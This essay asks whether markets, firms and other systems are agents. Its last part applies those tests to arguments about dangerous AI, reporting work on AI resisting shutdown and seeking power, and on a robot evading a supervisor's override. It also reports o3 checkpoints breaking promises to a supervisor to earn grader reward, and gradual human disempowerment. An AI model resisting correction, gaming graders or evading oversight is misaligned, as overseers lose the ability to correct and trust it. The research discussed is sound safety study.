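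Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B, a contract like this can make every member better off. If the group's preferences have no such gap, a utility function already describes its choices. The members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until the group acts as a single utility maximizer.

In the pizza example, the contract makes the pair choose as if they were maximizing the sum of their utilities, which is Negishi's W with equal weights. The contract fixes these weights because it is signed in advance. In an ordinary market, the weights can change whenever wealth changes hands, so the market has no stable goal.

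The argument is informal, and Wentworth and Lorell point out several gaps. It assumes that everyone agrees on how likely the offers are. It also assumes that the members plan ahead when they sign the contract but afterwards judge each trade only by its immediate result. If they planned ahead while trading too, they could accept anchovy whenever they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, without permanently giving up any veto. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues more broadly in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that arguments from the threat of exploitation are not theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions that may be false.

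Even if the argument is sound, it describes what traders have a reason to do, and real traders may not have done it. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who deny that markets have a representative agent to explain why they aren't rich, since if the gaps exist, anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge a share of the gains. Insurance and futures contracts already fill some of the gaps. But the full set of contracts would have to cover every way in which people might become richer or poorer, and people would have to sign before they knew which would happen. They can't do this for differences in their parents' wealth, which already exist when they are born.

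## Is a corporation one agent?

Compared with a market, a company has more of the contracts that could give a group a stable goal. Its employees agree in advance to follow instructions, keep to budgets and work for bonuses that someone else sets. The law treats the company as a single person that can own property and be sued. Kenton and colleagues also treat it as a single agent in their example of a firm that adjusts its price to how price-sensitive its customers are. Economists have checked whether real firms do this, and their findings depend on which price they examine.

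### One price for rich and poor neighbourhoods

Elasticity is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1 percent. In a standard model, a store whose customers have an elasticity of η (a negative number) makes the most profit at

price = cost × η ÷ (1 + η),

where the cost is that of supplying one more item. If η is −2.81, the best price is 1.55 times the cost. If customers are less sensitive and η is −2.22, it is 1.82 times the cost, which is 17 percent higher.

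In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) estimated price elasticities for 9,415 food stores in 64 chains from the weekly sales of 1,365 products between 2006 and 2014. Stores near the two ends of a typical chain's range have elasticities of −2.81 and −2.22, so their prices should differ by 17 percent to maximize profit. They actually differed by 0.4 percent, even though the average income was about $23,000 around some of a typical chain's stores and $42,000 around others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue, by adjusting its prices to each store.

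Price differences between chains follow the formula much more closely than those within chains. On a scale from 0 (no relation to the formula) to 1 (full agreement with it), the figure is 0.83 between chains and 0.09 within them. Similarly, when 114 stores passed from one chain to another, their prices stopped following the old chain's and started following the new one's, although the stores stayed in the same places.

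A uniform price might still be the most profitable one. If shoppers resent paying more than people in the next town, local prices could damage a chain's reputation and cost it more than $16.1 million in the long run. DellaVigna and Gentzkow heard both this explanation and managerial inertia from people in the industry. They suspect inertia matters more, but could not settle the question. Chains may also be unable to estimate price sensitivity accurately for a single store. If so, they haven't failed the adaptation test, because they never had a chance to learn how their stores differ.

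### Three departments and one fare

An airline should be a better candidate, because it has far more information about its customers and changes its fares constantly. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, obtained the internal data of a large US airline, including its demand forecasts and the code of its pricing software. The data covered 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years.

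No single person or program at the airline sets the price of a ticket. One department decides where to fly and with how many seats. The pricing department draws up the possible fares for each flight, and the revenue management department forecasts demand. A program then uses the capacity, fares and forecasts to calculate how many seats to sell at each fare.

The program extends a rule from 1972. Suppose leisure travellers book early at $100 and business travellers book late at $400. The airline should hold back seats for late bookers until the chance of selling the next one at $400 falls to 100 ÷ 400, or one in four. If every number of business travellers from 0 to 40 is about equally likely, it should hold back 30 seats, which leaves 70 at the low fare on a 100-seat plane.

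The program treats each flight separately, so it doesn't account for customers who switch to a later flight when an earlier one becomes expensive. It also doesn't use competitors' prices. The pricing department sets its menu of fares without using the airline's own forecasts. The menu nearly always includes a fare so low that the airline would take in more money by charging more and selling fewer tickets (Walsh, 2023, *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*).

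The revenue management department works around this by inflating its forecasts. In the example, raising the forecast by half, to between 0 and 60 business travellers, makes the program hold back 45 seats instead of 30, so the cheap fare sells out sooner. Walsh reports that the inflated forecasts remove about 60 percent of the underpriced tickets before customers see them.

Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the airline corrected these errors.

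| Who sets the prices | Revenue |
|---|---|
| The departments, as now | 100 |
| The departments, after the pricing department drops the fares that look too low according to the forecasts | 95 |
| A single planner with unbiased forecasts | 114 |

Fixing the menu alone loses money because the forecasts used to fix it are themselves biased. Fixing the forecasts alone also loses money. Even the best forecast they found for the existing menus, which exaggerated demand over 50 percent more than the current one, would raise revenue by less than 1 percent. Each department is therefore doing about as well as it can given what the other does, at least among the changes that Hortaçsu and colleagues tried. (They couldn't search every combination of menus and forecasts, and they could simulate the single planner only on routes with at most two flights a day.)

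The theorem behind the adaptation test assumes that an agent chooses the best policy after every change. The airline as a whole falls well short of that, while its departments come fairly close.

### Five prices for a dozen eggs

Other firms do respond to their customers in detail, increasingly through software. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, cite evidence that landlords who use rent-setting programs respond more to booms and busts than other landlords in the same market. They also describe a company that runs gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums. It used to change its prices only twice a year, partly because printing new tags took so much work, but it then installed electronic shelf labels so that a program could change the prices.

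The grocery delivery company Instacart went further and experimented with prices on its customers. In September 2025, researchers had 437 volunteers fill the same baskets from the same stores at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a report by two advocacy groups and Consumer Reports, analysed the 193 usable responses and found more than one price for 74 percent of the items. A dozen eggs at one Safeway store in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The year before, Instacart's chief executive had told investors that its tools helped find where customers were more price-sensitive and set prices accordingly.

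Instacart said it assigned the prices at random, and the volunteers' age, race, gender and income did not explain who saw which price. A company would vary prices at random to measure price sensitivity, much as the extremum-seeking fan controller tried different settings.

The company stopped the tests in December 2025 after public criticism, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). This somewhat supports the idea that chains keep prices uniform to avoid angering customers. The physical obstacles to local pricing are shrinking, though. Owens (2026) testified to the US Senate that Kroger and Walmart had both announced plans to expand electronic labels throughout their stores.

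### Which price is the decision?

The evidence supports different answers for different variables. If the variable is the price of milk in one supermarket and the experimenter changes how price-sensitive the neighbours are, the price will probably stay the same, so there is no arrow to draw. If the variable is the chain's general price level and the change affects all its customers, an arrow is likely, though the evidence for it is a comparison between chains, which is weaker than an experiment. An airline's pricing program adjusts fares when the number of people who want to fly on a given day changes, but it cannot respond to a change in how readily they switch between flights; a member of staff would have to notice that.

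For the price to count as a decision, the response must also disappear when the price has no effects. The river failed this condition, but airlines seem to meet it. Until deregulation in the late 1970s, the US government controlled fares, and Hortaçsu and colleagues note that "pricing" at an airline then meant filing new binders of fares. Once airlines could choose, they began to offer lower fares to people who booked early, and built software to limit how many of these fares they sold. We should expect this of a system that adapts its prices to bring in revenue.

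So companies pass the adaptation test for agency, but only for prices that somebody has the information and authority to change. The test has not yet shown whether the agent is the company or somebody in it.

### How the test counts agents

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding decisions and utilities also counts agents. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, either directly or through other decisions or utilities.

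Kenton and colleagues show how the procedure can go wrong with the assistance game, in which a robot helps a person without knowing what the person wants and has to work it out from the person's choices. Both receive the same utility. Because this shared utility connects all their decisions, the procedure counts them as one agent. The researchers call this result incorrect and suggest that a future version could separate the two by considering what each knows when deciding.

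The airline's departments also share a goal. Hortaçsu and colleagues found no sign that the airline judges them by conflicting standards, and their model assumes that both departments aim to maximize the firm's profit. Because the procedure counts goals, it would merge the departments into one agent, even though their failure to coordinate keeps the airline from behaving like one.

The opposite problem arises in a common design for reinforcement learning. A critic is trained only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an actor is trained only to choose the action with the highest prediction. The procedure finds two agents with different utilities, but if the modeller leaves the predictions out of the model, it finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions but warn against a third that treats only the critic as an agent,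 because it would suggest that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. A reader of their online summary preferred to model the pair as one agent, with the critic's predictions as part of the actor's decision rule.

A company could work in the same way. Suppose a shop sells 100 − p shirts at a price of p. A forecaster paid for accuracy predicts the profit at three prices, and a manager paid to follow the forecasts picks the price with the highest predicted profit.

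| Price | Predicted profit if a shirt costs 40 | Predicted profit if a shirt costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 800 | 0 |
| 70 | 900 | 300 |
| 80 | 800 | 400 |

When the cost of a shirt rises from 40 to 60, the price rises from 70 to 80, as it should in a firm that wants profit. But the manager is still picking the highest number and the forecaster is still trying to be accurate. Neither of them values profit for its own sake. A company can therefore have a goal, by this test, that none of the people running it has. (Whoever designed their pay presumably did want profit, so the argument about a thermostat's designer applies here too.)

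Whether shareholders and managers count as one agent or two depends on how finely the modeller describes the money. The shareholders, who choose the managers, and the managers, who set the prices, form one agent if the only utility in the model is "profit", but two if the model separates dividends from managers' bonuses. A competitor who wants to predict next month's prices can use the simpler model. An auditor needs the two-agent model, because the simpler one can't represent a manager increasing a bonus at the shareholders' expense.

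### Three directors and a factory

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a different argument that companies can be agents in their own right. In *Group Agency* (2011), they say an agent must have beliefs about the world, have goals, and be able to act on both. Their argument that a group can have its own beliefs starts from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three directors have agreed to build a factory if demand will grow (P) and the company can get a loan (Q).

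| | P: demand will grow | Q: the company can get a loan | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | yes | yes | yes |
| Beth | yes | no | no |
| Carlos | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the board accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The board can't act on all three positions, and a bank that asked it to explain them would get a contradictory answer.

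The board can avoid this by adopting a procedure, but the same opinions among the directors can then lead to different decisions, depending on the procedure. If the board votes only on P and Q separately and accepts whatever follows, it builds the factory against the judgement of two of the three directors. If it votes only on "P and Q" and takes no position on the reasons, it doesn't build.

With a third condition, R, the gap can be wider. If each of the three directors rejects a different condition, every condition still passes by two votes to one. A board that votes on each condition then accepts "P and Q and R", which every director believes is false.

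In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no clever voting rule removes the problem. If a group has to judge connected questions like these, no procedure can satisfy all of the following requirements:

- It works for any consistent opinions that the members may have.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question from the votes on that question alone, by the same rule for all of them.
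- Its results are always complete and consistent.

To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes take a position that most of its members reject. List and Pettit infer that such a group has attitudes of its own. They think the members' opinions and the procedure together determine these attitudes. But nobody can find out what the company thinks about the factory just by asking each director about it.

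An individualist can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If the directors' opinions and the procedure determine everything, then describing three people and a voting rule is a complete account, and "the company believes that P and Q" is only shorthand for that description. A calculator could apply the same rule to the same votes, and nobody would say the calculator believes anything about the factory. The shorthand may even mislead. If the directors vote on P and Q separately, Beth can stop the factory by voting against P even though she thinks demand will grow, and the company's apparent belief about demand would then reflect what she wants.

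A company's attitudes can't be dismissed just because something at a lower level determines them, since nerve cells determine a person's beliefs in much the same way. The individualist has a better argument, which is that directors have opinions and nerve cells don't. The company's behavior can therefore always be described in terms of the directors' real beliefs and goals instead, and the question is which description predicts better. A bank that wants to know whether the company will repay a loan does well to rely on the company's stated position, because it binds the directors and their successors, but someone who wants to know how the board will vote next month would do better to talk to Beth.

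### Goals settled by bargaining

The dilemma is about beliefs, but List and Pettit's account also requires goals. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that groups, unlike people, do not have goals in the ordinary sense. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who bargain over what it will do. Some members accept money to go along with the others, and some hold out for a particular policy. Budgets and precedents keep the bargain fairly stable, somewhat as contracts did for the pair who disagreed about pizza.

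The bargain can be inconsistent. A sales department wants large stocks so that no customer has to wait, and a finance department wants small stocks because they tie up money. In Cyert and March's account, a firm seldom works out the best compromise. It sets an acceptable level for each goal and deals with whichever one is falling short, so stocks grow after customers complain and shrink after cash runs short. A single utility function would predict this badly. The compression test might do better by modeling the firm as an agent that occasionally switches goals, like the triangle that headed for one balloon and then another.

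Cyert and March also expected firms to give members of the coalition more than is needed to keep them, in the form of comforts, spare staff or unhurried work. When profits fall, the firm finds savings that it would have made years earlier if it had been maximizing profit all along.

They also noticed that departments distort the information they pass on, and Hortaçsu and colleagues compare the airline's inflated forecasts to this. But the motive seems different. A sales department might exaggerate demand to get a bigger budget, whereas the airline's analysts exaggerate it to make up for fares that are too low.

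### Travellers on the road from Chicago

Companies might look like profit maximizers even if nobody in them is good at maximizing profit. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving the next day, although none of them planned the route. Alchian argued that competition similarly removes firms that lose money, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He allowed that firms also imitate successful rivals and learn by trial and error, but his argument doesn't depend on their knowing what would maximize their profit.

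Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are arranged as if each one had worked out how to get the most sunlight. If firms that fall far short of maximum profit tend to disappear, economists can predict how the rest will behave by assuming that they maximize profit.

Edith Penrose had already objected to the biological comparison in 1952. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, but firms don't breed. New firms appear because people expect to make money, so the theory depends on the desire for profit, which it was supposed to do without. Firms also have nothing like genes to pass successful ways of working on to their successors. And people in firms can deliberately change the conditions they compete in, for example by creating demand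 for a new product.

The pricing studies suggest a further difficulty, which is that selection among chains is slow. Suppose chains that adjust their prices to each store have a tenth of the market, and that they use the extra profit of 1.6 percent of revenue to grow 1.6 percent a year faster than the others. By the replicator rule, the ratio of their market share to the other chains' share grows by a factor of 1.016 each year. To reach half the market, they need that ratio to rise from 1/9 to 1, which would take 138 years, longer than supermarkets have existed.

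Competition can't remove a weakness that all the competitors share, because an airline that prices badly can survive as long as its rivals price about as badly. Hortaçsu and colleagues found from job advertisements that every major US airline, including the low-cost carriers and recently founded ones, has the same division between pricing and revenue management.

Some evidence is more favorable to Alchian. In a survey of 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, published in 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found that bad management was more common where competition was weak. Competition seems to eliminate the worst firms or push them to improve, but this effect is much weaker than eliminating every firm that isn't a maximizer.

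The adaptation test shows why the difference between Alchian's firms and the firm in Kenton and colleagues' example matters. If the petrol stations move to another road, a traveller with a fixed route keeps driving and runs out of fuel. Only the mix of surviving travellers changes, as the mix of moths did when the trees turned black. A firm that survives because its fixed habits happen to suit the market is a device, however closely its prices match the formula. While conditions stay the same, we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximizes profit, but that assumption is most likely to fail just after conditions change.

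### Who meant to cheat the emissions test?

In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

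The car itself did not intend to deceive anyone. It followed a rule much like that of the digital organisms that stopped copying themselves when they received the numbers from Ofria's test. But the organisms' rule came from mutation and selection, while people wrote the car's software, knowing what the test measured and what would happen if the cars failed. If regulators had measured emissions on the road from the start, those people would have written different software. We should therefore look for the intention, under the adaptation test, among the people who developed the car.

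According to US prosecutors, engineers realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the American limits and sell well. A company can put its engineers in that position without anyone at the top deciding to cheat. One manager may insist on low cost, another on performance and a third on meeting the limits. Each demand may be reasonable alone, and perhaps nobody has judged whether all three can be met together. This has the same structure as the vote on P, Q and R. It may not be what happened at Volkswagen. How much senior executives knew has been a matter for the courts, and American and German courts have convicted several former employees.

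The company also pleaded guilty in the United States, in 2017. That doesn't show that it had an intention beyond those of its staff, because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. List and Pettit give a reason to hold the company itself responsible as well as individuals. If only individuals could be at fault, a company could divide up its work so that no one's part in a serious wrong was large enough to deserve blame.

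The answer affects what a regulator should do. If only a few engineers had the intention, replacing them should be enough. But if the same targets and bonuses would lead their successors to the same solution, the regulator should expect the company to adapt to whatever the test measures, and should measure the cars on the road.

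## Do the verdicts track what arguments about dangerous AI assume?

The arguments that some AI systems could become dangerous rely on properties more specific than agency. Dogs and mice are agents too, so classifying an AI system as an agent doesn't by itself show that it is dangerous. A test of agency is useful to those arguments only if the systems that pass it tend to have the more specific properties.

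### From winning at chess to seeking power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to pursue certain other aims, even if nobody programmed them in. His example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so if it can work out the consequences of its actions, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has reasons to get more computing power, if necessary from other people's machines, and to keep anyone from changing its goal.

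Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure the power a situation gives by how well a perfect decision-maker could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose a system will end up permanently in one of ten states, one of which is being off, and we give each state a random value between 0 and 1. If the system lets people switch it off, it gets the value of the off state, which is 1/2 on average. If it stays on, it can choose the best of the other nine states, which is worth 9/10 on average. Staying on is better for nine out of ten ways of assigning the values.

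Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. They only conjecture that the same is true of gathering resources. Their theorems cover perfect decision-makers in finite environments. "Most" here means most possible goals, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose goals at random.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that a decision-maker doesn't have to be perfect to tend to seek power. Suppose the video game character Pac-Man can end up with a cherry, with an apple, or dead. For every set of values that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with each fruit's in turn gives two sets that make a fruit the best outcome. Any procedure whose choices follow such swaps will therefore avoid death for most sets of values.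 Even a procedure that ignores the values and picks at random qualifies, since it picks a fruit two times in three.

This result does not apply to a thermostat, even though a thermostat is highly retargetable. Its dial only moves the target from one temperature to another. No setting makes the thermostat stop someone from unplugging it, so it is not retargetable between the two outcomes that matter here.

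*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out more fully what such arguments assume. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent fairly accurately what the system would gain from having power over people. Omohundro's robot needs planning and strategic awareness to notice that staying on would help it win, and advanced abilities to do much to keep itself on.

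The arguments also assume that the system's goal carries over to new situations. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. A system that broke down in unfamiliar conditions would be unreliable, but it would not competently pursue the wrong goal.

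### Six properties in five systems

The table shows which of the disputed systems have the properties that these arguments rely on. It also shows which systems behave differently when tested, because that makes the other properties harder to detect.

| Property | River | Thermostat | Natural selection | Market | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | no | no | no | mostly only its traders | yes, through its staff |
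| Model of the world | no | no | no | forecasts at most | yes |
| Goal that carries over | a fixed tendency | within limits | yes | no stable goal | often |
| Acquiring resources | sometimes | no | organisms do | its members do | yes |
| Resisting correction | returns to its course | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaving differently under test | no | no | yes | its members may | yes |

The internal-search criterion tracks planning more closely than the other tests, though a thermostat that compares only two options also passes it. The adaptation test doesn't track planning, because the moths met its two conditions for a decision without planning, and the thermostat with a fixed formula for the room failed it despite planning.

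Planning matters for safety because a system that can't plan has to try a harmful strategy before it can come to rely on it. Natural selection, for example, doesn't plan, and doctors usually see scattered cases of a drug-resistant infection before it becomes common. A system that plans could reject many ineffective ways to avoid being switched off without trying any of them, so its overseers might see no failed attempts before the successful one.

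### When does competence require a model of the world?

A system that plans needs a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any system needs one to be competent at many different goals that take several steps. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules, and a way to get from any state to any other.

We can recover the agent's model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a door that sticks, and each push opens it with a probability p that we don't know. We give the robot two ways to succeed over its next 100 pushes. It can turn left first and succeed if the door opens at most r times, or turn right first and succeed if the door opens more than r times. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent turns right whenever r is 29 or less and left whenever r is 30 or more. We can infer from the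 value of r where it switches that p is about 0.3.

An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in our estimate of p is then at most

√(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recovered models still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random or can't observe everything, and reduces the number of goals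 the agent must be able to achieve.

An ordinary thermostat falls outside the theorem because it has a single goal and needs only one step to make progress toward it. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even perfect success at goals for the next step doesn't require a model. In the invented room from the thermostat example, "on at 20, off at 21" is the best rule for the next step with any heater that adds between 1.2 and 3 degrees, so someone who knew only the rule couldn't tell a weak heater from one twice as strong.

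As Richens and colleagues point out, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each situation in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every situation, which would hardly be a model of anything, so the theorem does not show that every successful controller, including a thermostat, contains a model.

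The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent plans by using this information to predict the results of its actions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had reached a related result for agents that have one goal but face many changes to their surroundings. They imagine a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there from the first day, without experimenting on patients, the doctor must know a good deal about how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. They prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes with a large enough range of changes that it is told about. Their proof doesn't cover choices that alter the environment, as turning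 on a heater alters a room, though they expect that this restriction could be removed.

Richens and Everitt's result depends on a difference that the adaptation test misses. Moths and adaptive controllers respond to a change only after trying different options in the new conditions, which doesn't require a model. The doctor in Richens and Everitt's example has to respond correctly on first hearing of the change. To test for a model of the world, an experimenter should therefore announce the change and watch what the system does first. A population of moths could not pass this test, but a company might, since its managers can discuss a new tax before it takes effect.

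### Whose goal carries over?

A river's tendency to run downhill carries over to any terrain, but it involves no competence that could serve the wrong goal. A thermostat's target carries over to new weather, as long as the heater is strong enough and comes on when the room is too cold rather than too warm. A corporation may carry the pursuit of profit into an entirely different business. Nintendo, for example, began in 1889 as a maker of playing cards.

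We have to distinguish the goal of natural selection from the goals of the organisms it produces. Selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar when sweet foods were scarce and nourishing. Sugar is now cheap and too much of it harms people, but they still like it. The taste has outlasted the reproductive advantage that favoured it.

This is a problem for the proposal to test a system together with its creation process. Suppose we apply the adaptation test to Langosco's game-playing program and its training as one system. The training rewarded reaching the coin, and putting the coin somewhere else would have led to a different policy, so the test identifies getting the coin as the utility. The result would be the same if the program had really learned to look for coins. The test therefore misses the difference between what the training rewarded and what the program learned to pursue, and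 the argument about danger depends on that difference.

An experimenter can find this gap only by testing the finished program in changed conditions, as with the maze whose doors were all red. MEG and the compression test can't reveal it while the coin stays in its usual place.

### Gaining resources and resisting correction

A system can gain resources without pursuing anything. A steep river can erode the land at its upper end until it breaks through a ridge and captures the water of a river on the other side. The extra water makes it cut faster, which may help it capture more. Gravity and erosion are enough to explain this, and nothing suggests that the river would look for another source of water if someone blocked the gap. By contrast, a corporation that tried to buy a supplier to secure its raw materials would probably look for another source if the purchase were blocked.

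The attractor test has a similar problem with correction. It detects whether a system keeps tending toward the same outcome despite obstacles, but not whether the system protects its goal from the people in charge of it. The Mississippi shows the first kind of robustness. The US Army Corps of Engineers has operated dams and gates since 1963 to stop the river from taking a shorter, steeper route to the sea, and a flood nearly destroyed part of the works in 1973. A thermostat is also robust in this way, because it keeps heating a room when a window is open, but it does nothing to stop someone from turning its dial.

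Natural selection can defeat correction without anyone planning to resist it. Hospitals were finding penicillin-resistant bacteria within a few years of the drug's widespread use in the 1940s, and researchers attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to drug-resistant bacteria. Markets also work around restrictions, as when smugglers supplied Americans with alcohol during Prohibition. Corporations can plan their resistance to correction. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

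A system can behave differently under test without having any foresight, as both the digital organisms and Volkswagen's cars showed. An inspector who discovers that an AI system behaves better under test still has to find out whether the system itself predicts what the test is for.

### Trying to influence people, or doing so by accident

Kenton and colleagues make the best case for using the adaptation test in safety work. They argue that it distinguishes influence a system is trying to have from incidental influence, because only a system that is trying would adapt if its actions had different effects.

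Suppose two video services push their users toward more extreme opinions. One always recommends the newest videos on subjects a user has chosen, and many of these happen to be extreme. The other has learned that people with extreme opinions click more often, so it recommends videos that make opinions more extreme. If people changed so that extreme videos made them more moderate, the first service would keep recommending the same videos, but the second would learn to recommend different ones.

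A record of which videos people saw and how their opinions changed might not show which service is which, but the difference affects what engineers should do. Removing the extreme videos would probably fix the service that recommends by subject. The service that has learned to change opinions might find other videos with the same effect, so its engineers would need to change its goal.

Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a system whose decisions a human can override. The system's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works, so they draw an arrow from the override mechanism to the policy. For example, a supervisor might stop a warehouse robot whenever it takes a short cut through a crowded area. A robot that adapts may start taking the long way round, as the supervisor intended, or it may find a short cut that the supervisor can't see. The arrow shows only that the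 robot takes the supervisor into account, so the engineers still have to check its route to tell whether it is obeying the supervisor or evading them.

### Frozen models that adapt

Kenton and colleagues claimed in 2022 that a frozen policy, meaning one whose internal settings no longer change, is generally not an agent. That claim fits a program that has learned to play only one game, but it doesn't fit language models. A language model's settings also stay fixed while people use it, but it can change what it does in response to what it reads. If a user tells an AI coding assistant that the "save" command now deletes files, the assistant can avoid the command without first losing a file.

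In 2025, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* had already described language models as adapting to context without changing their internal settings, while classing the thermostat as not adaptive. One could treat the whole conversation as input to a single fixed policy, as with the comparing thermostat, but this would mean that a person with a fixed way of learning never adapts either.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to running the adaptation test on a large language model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model would do what its users and developers wanted or what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. Telling the model what the grader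 would reward might not have worked, because a model can recognize such a statement as a test. In one such case, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward it for doing so.

They therefore trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and finishing a programming task.

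| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the training run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the training run | 87% | 9% |

In the adaptation test's terms, this is evidence of an arrow from what the grader rewards to the model's policy, and the arrow became much stronger during training. It also means the late version could look honest in an evaluation just because it believed the grader valued honesty.

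Unlike Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the experiment changed what the model believed about the grader, not the grader itself, and did so by training the model further instead of keeping it frozen. Højmark and colleagues also didn't try to determine whether a model seeks high scores for their own sake or for another reason, such as avoiding modification. Kenton and colleagues' conditions for a terminal edge could distinguish the two in principle. An experimenter would have to convince the model that its score had no further consequences, then see whether it still did what the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they may not hold for longer projects.

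### Harm that no single agent plans

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2021 that looking for a dangerous agent can distract us from dangerous processes. In one of his stories, companies hand over their management to AI systems because they would otherwise lose business to competitors that do. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, and too fast for people to follow. They eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping one company would change little, because the others would take over its business. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it leads to the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

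The attractor test is the most likely to detect such a process, because it is lax enough not to require any part of the process to want the result. To apply it, one can check whether the outcome stays the same when a company leaves the market or another replaces it.

Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, replied that this story still depends on individual AI systems failing to do what people want. If the systems running the companies were trying to help their owners, who want to stay alive, they would warn the owners of the danger and help them agree on limits. This is a good objection to the idea that the danger would take everyone by surprise. But owners who understand the danger may still find it hard to agree on limits, as countries have with fishing.

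In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of Critch's argument. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, the need will weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They compare this with states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so can be less responsive to what those citizens want.

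Negishi's weighted sum of utilities shows how this could happen in a market. In a simple case, where an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, each person's weight in the sum equals their income. A household whose income falls from £30,000 to £3,000 because software has replaced its work therefore counts for a tenth as much. The market may work as efficiently as before, no trader needs to have intended the change, and checking each AI system for agency would not reveal it.

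The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers found a cheap method of making each AI system do what its user intends, because people could then use AI advisers to see the problem coming and act on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions people would turn to are exposed to the same pressures. For example, a household with a loyal AI adviser and a tenth of its former income could ask the government to tax those who had gained from the change, but by then the government might depend more on those people's money than on the household's work.
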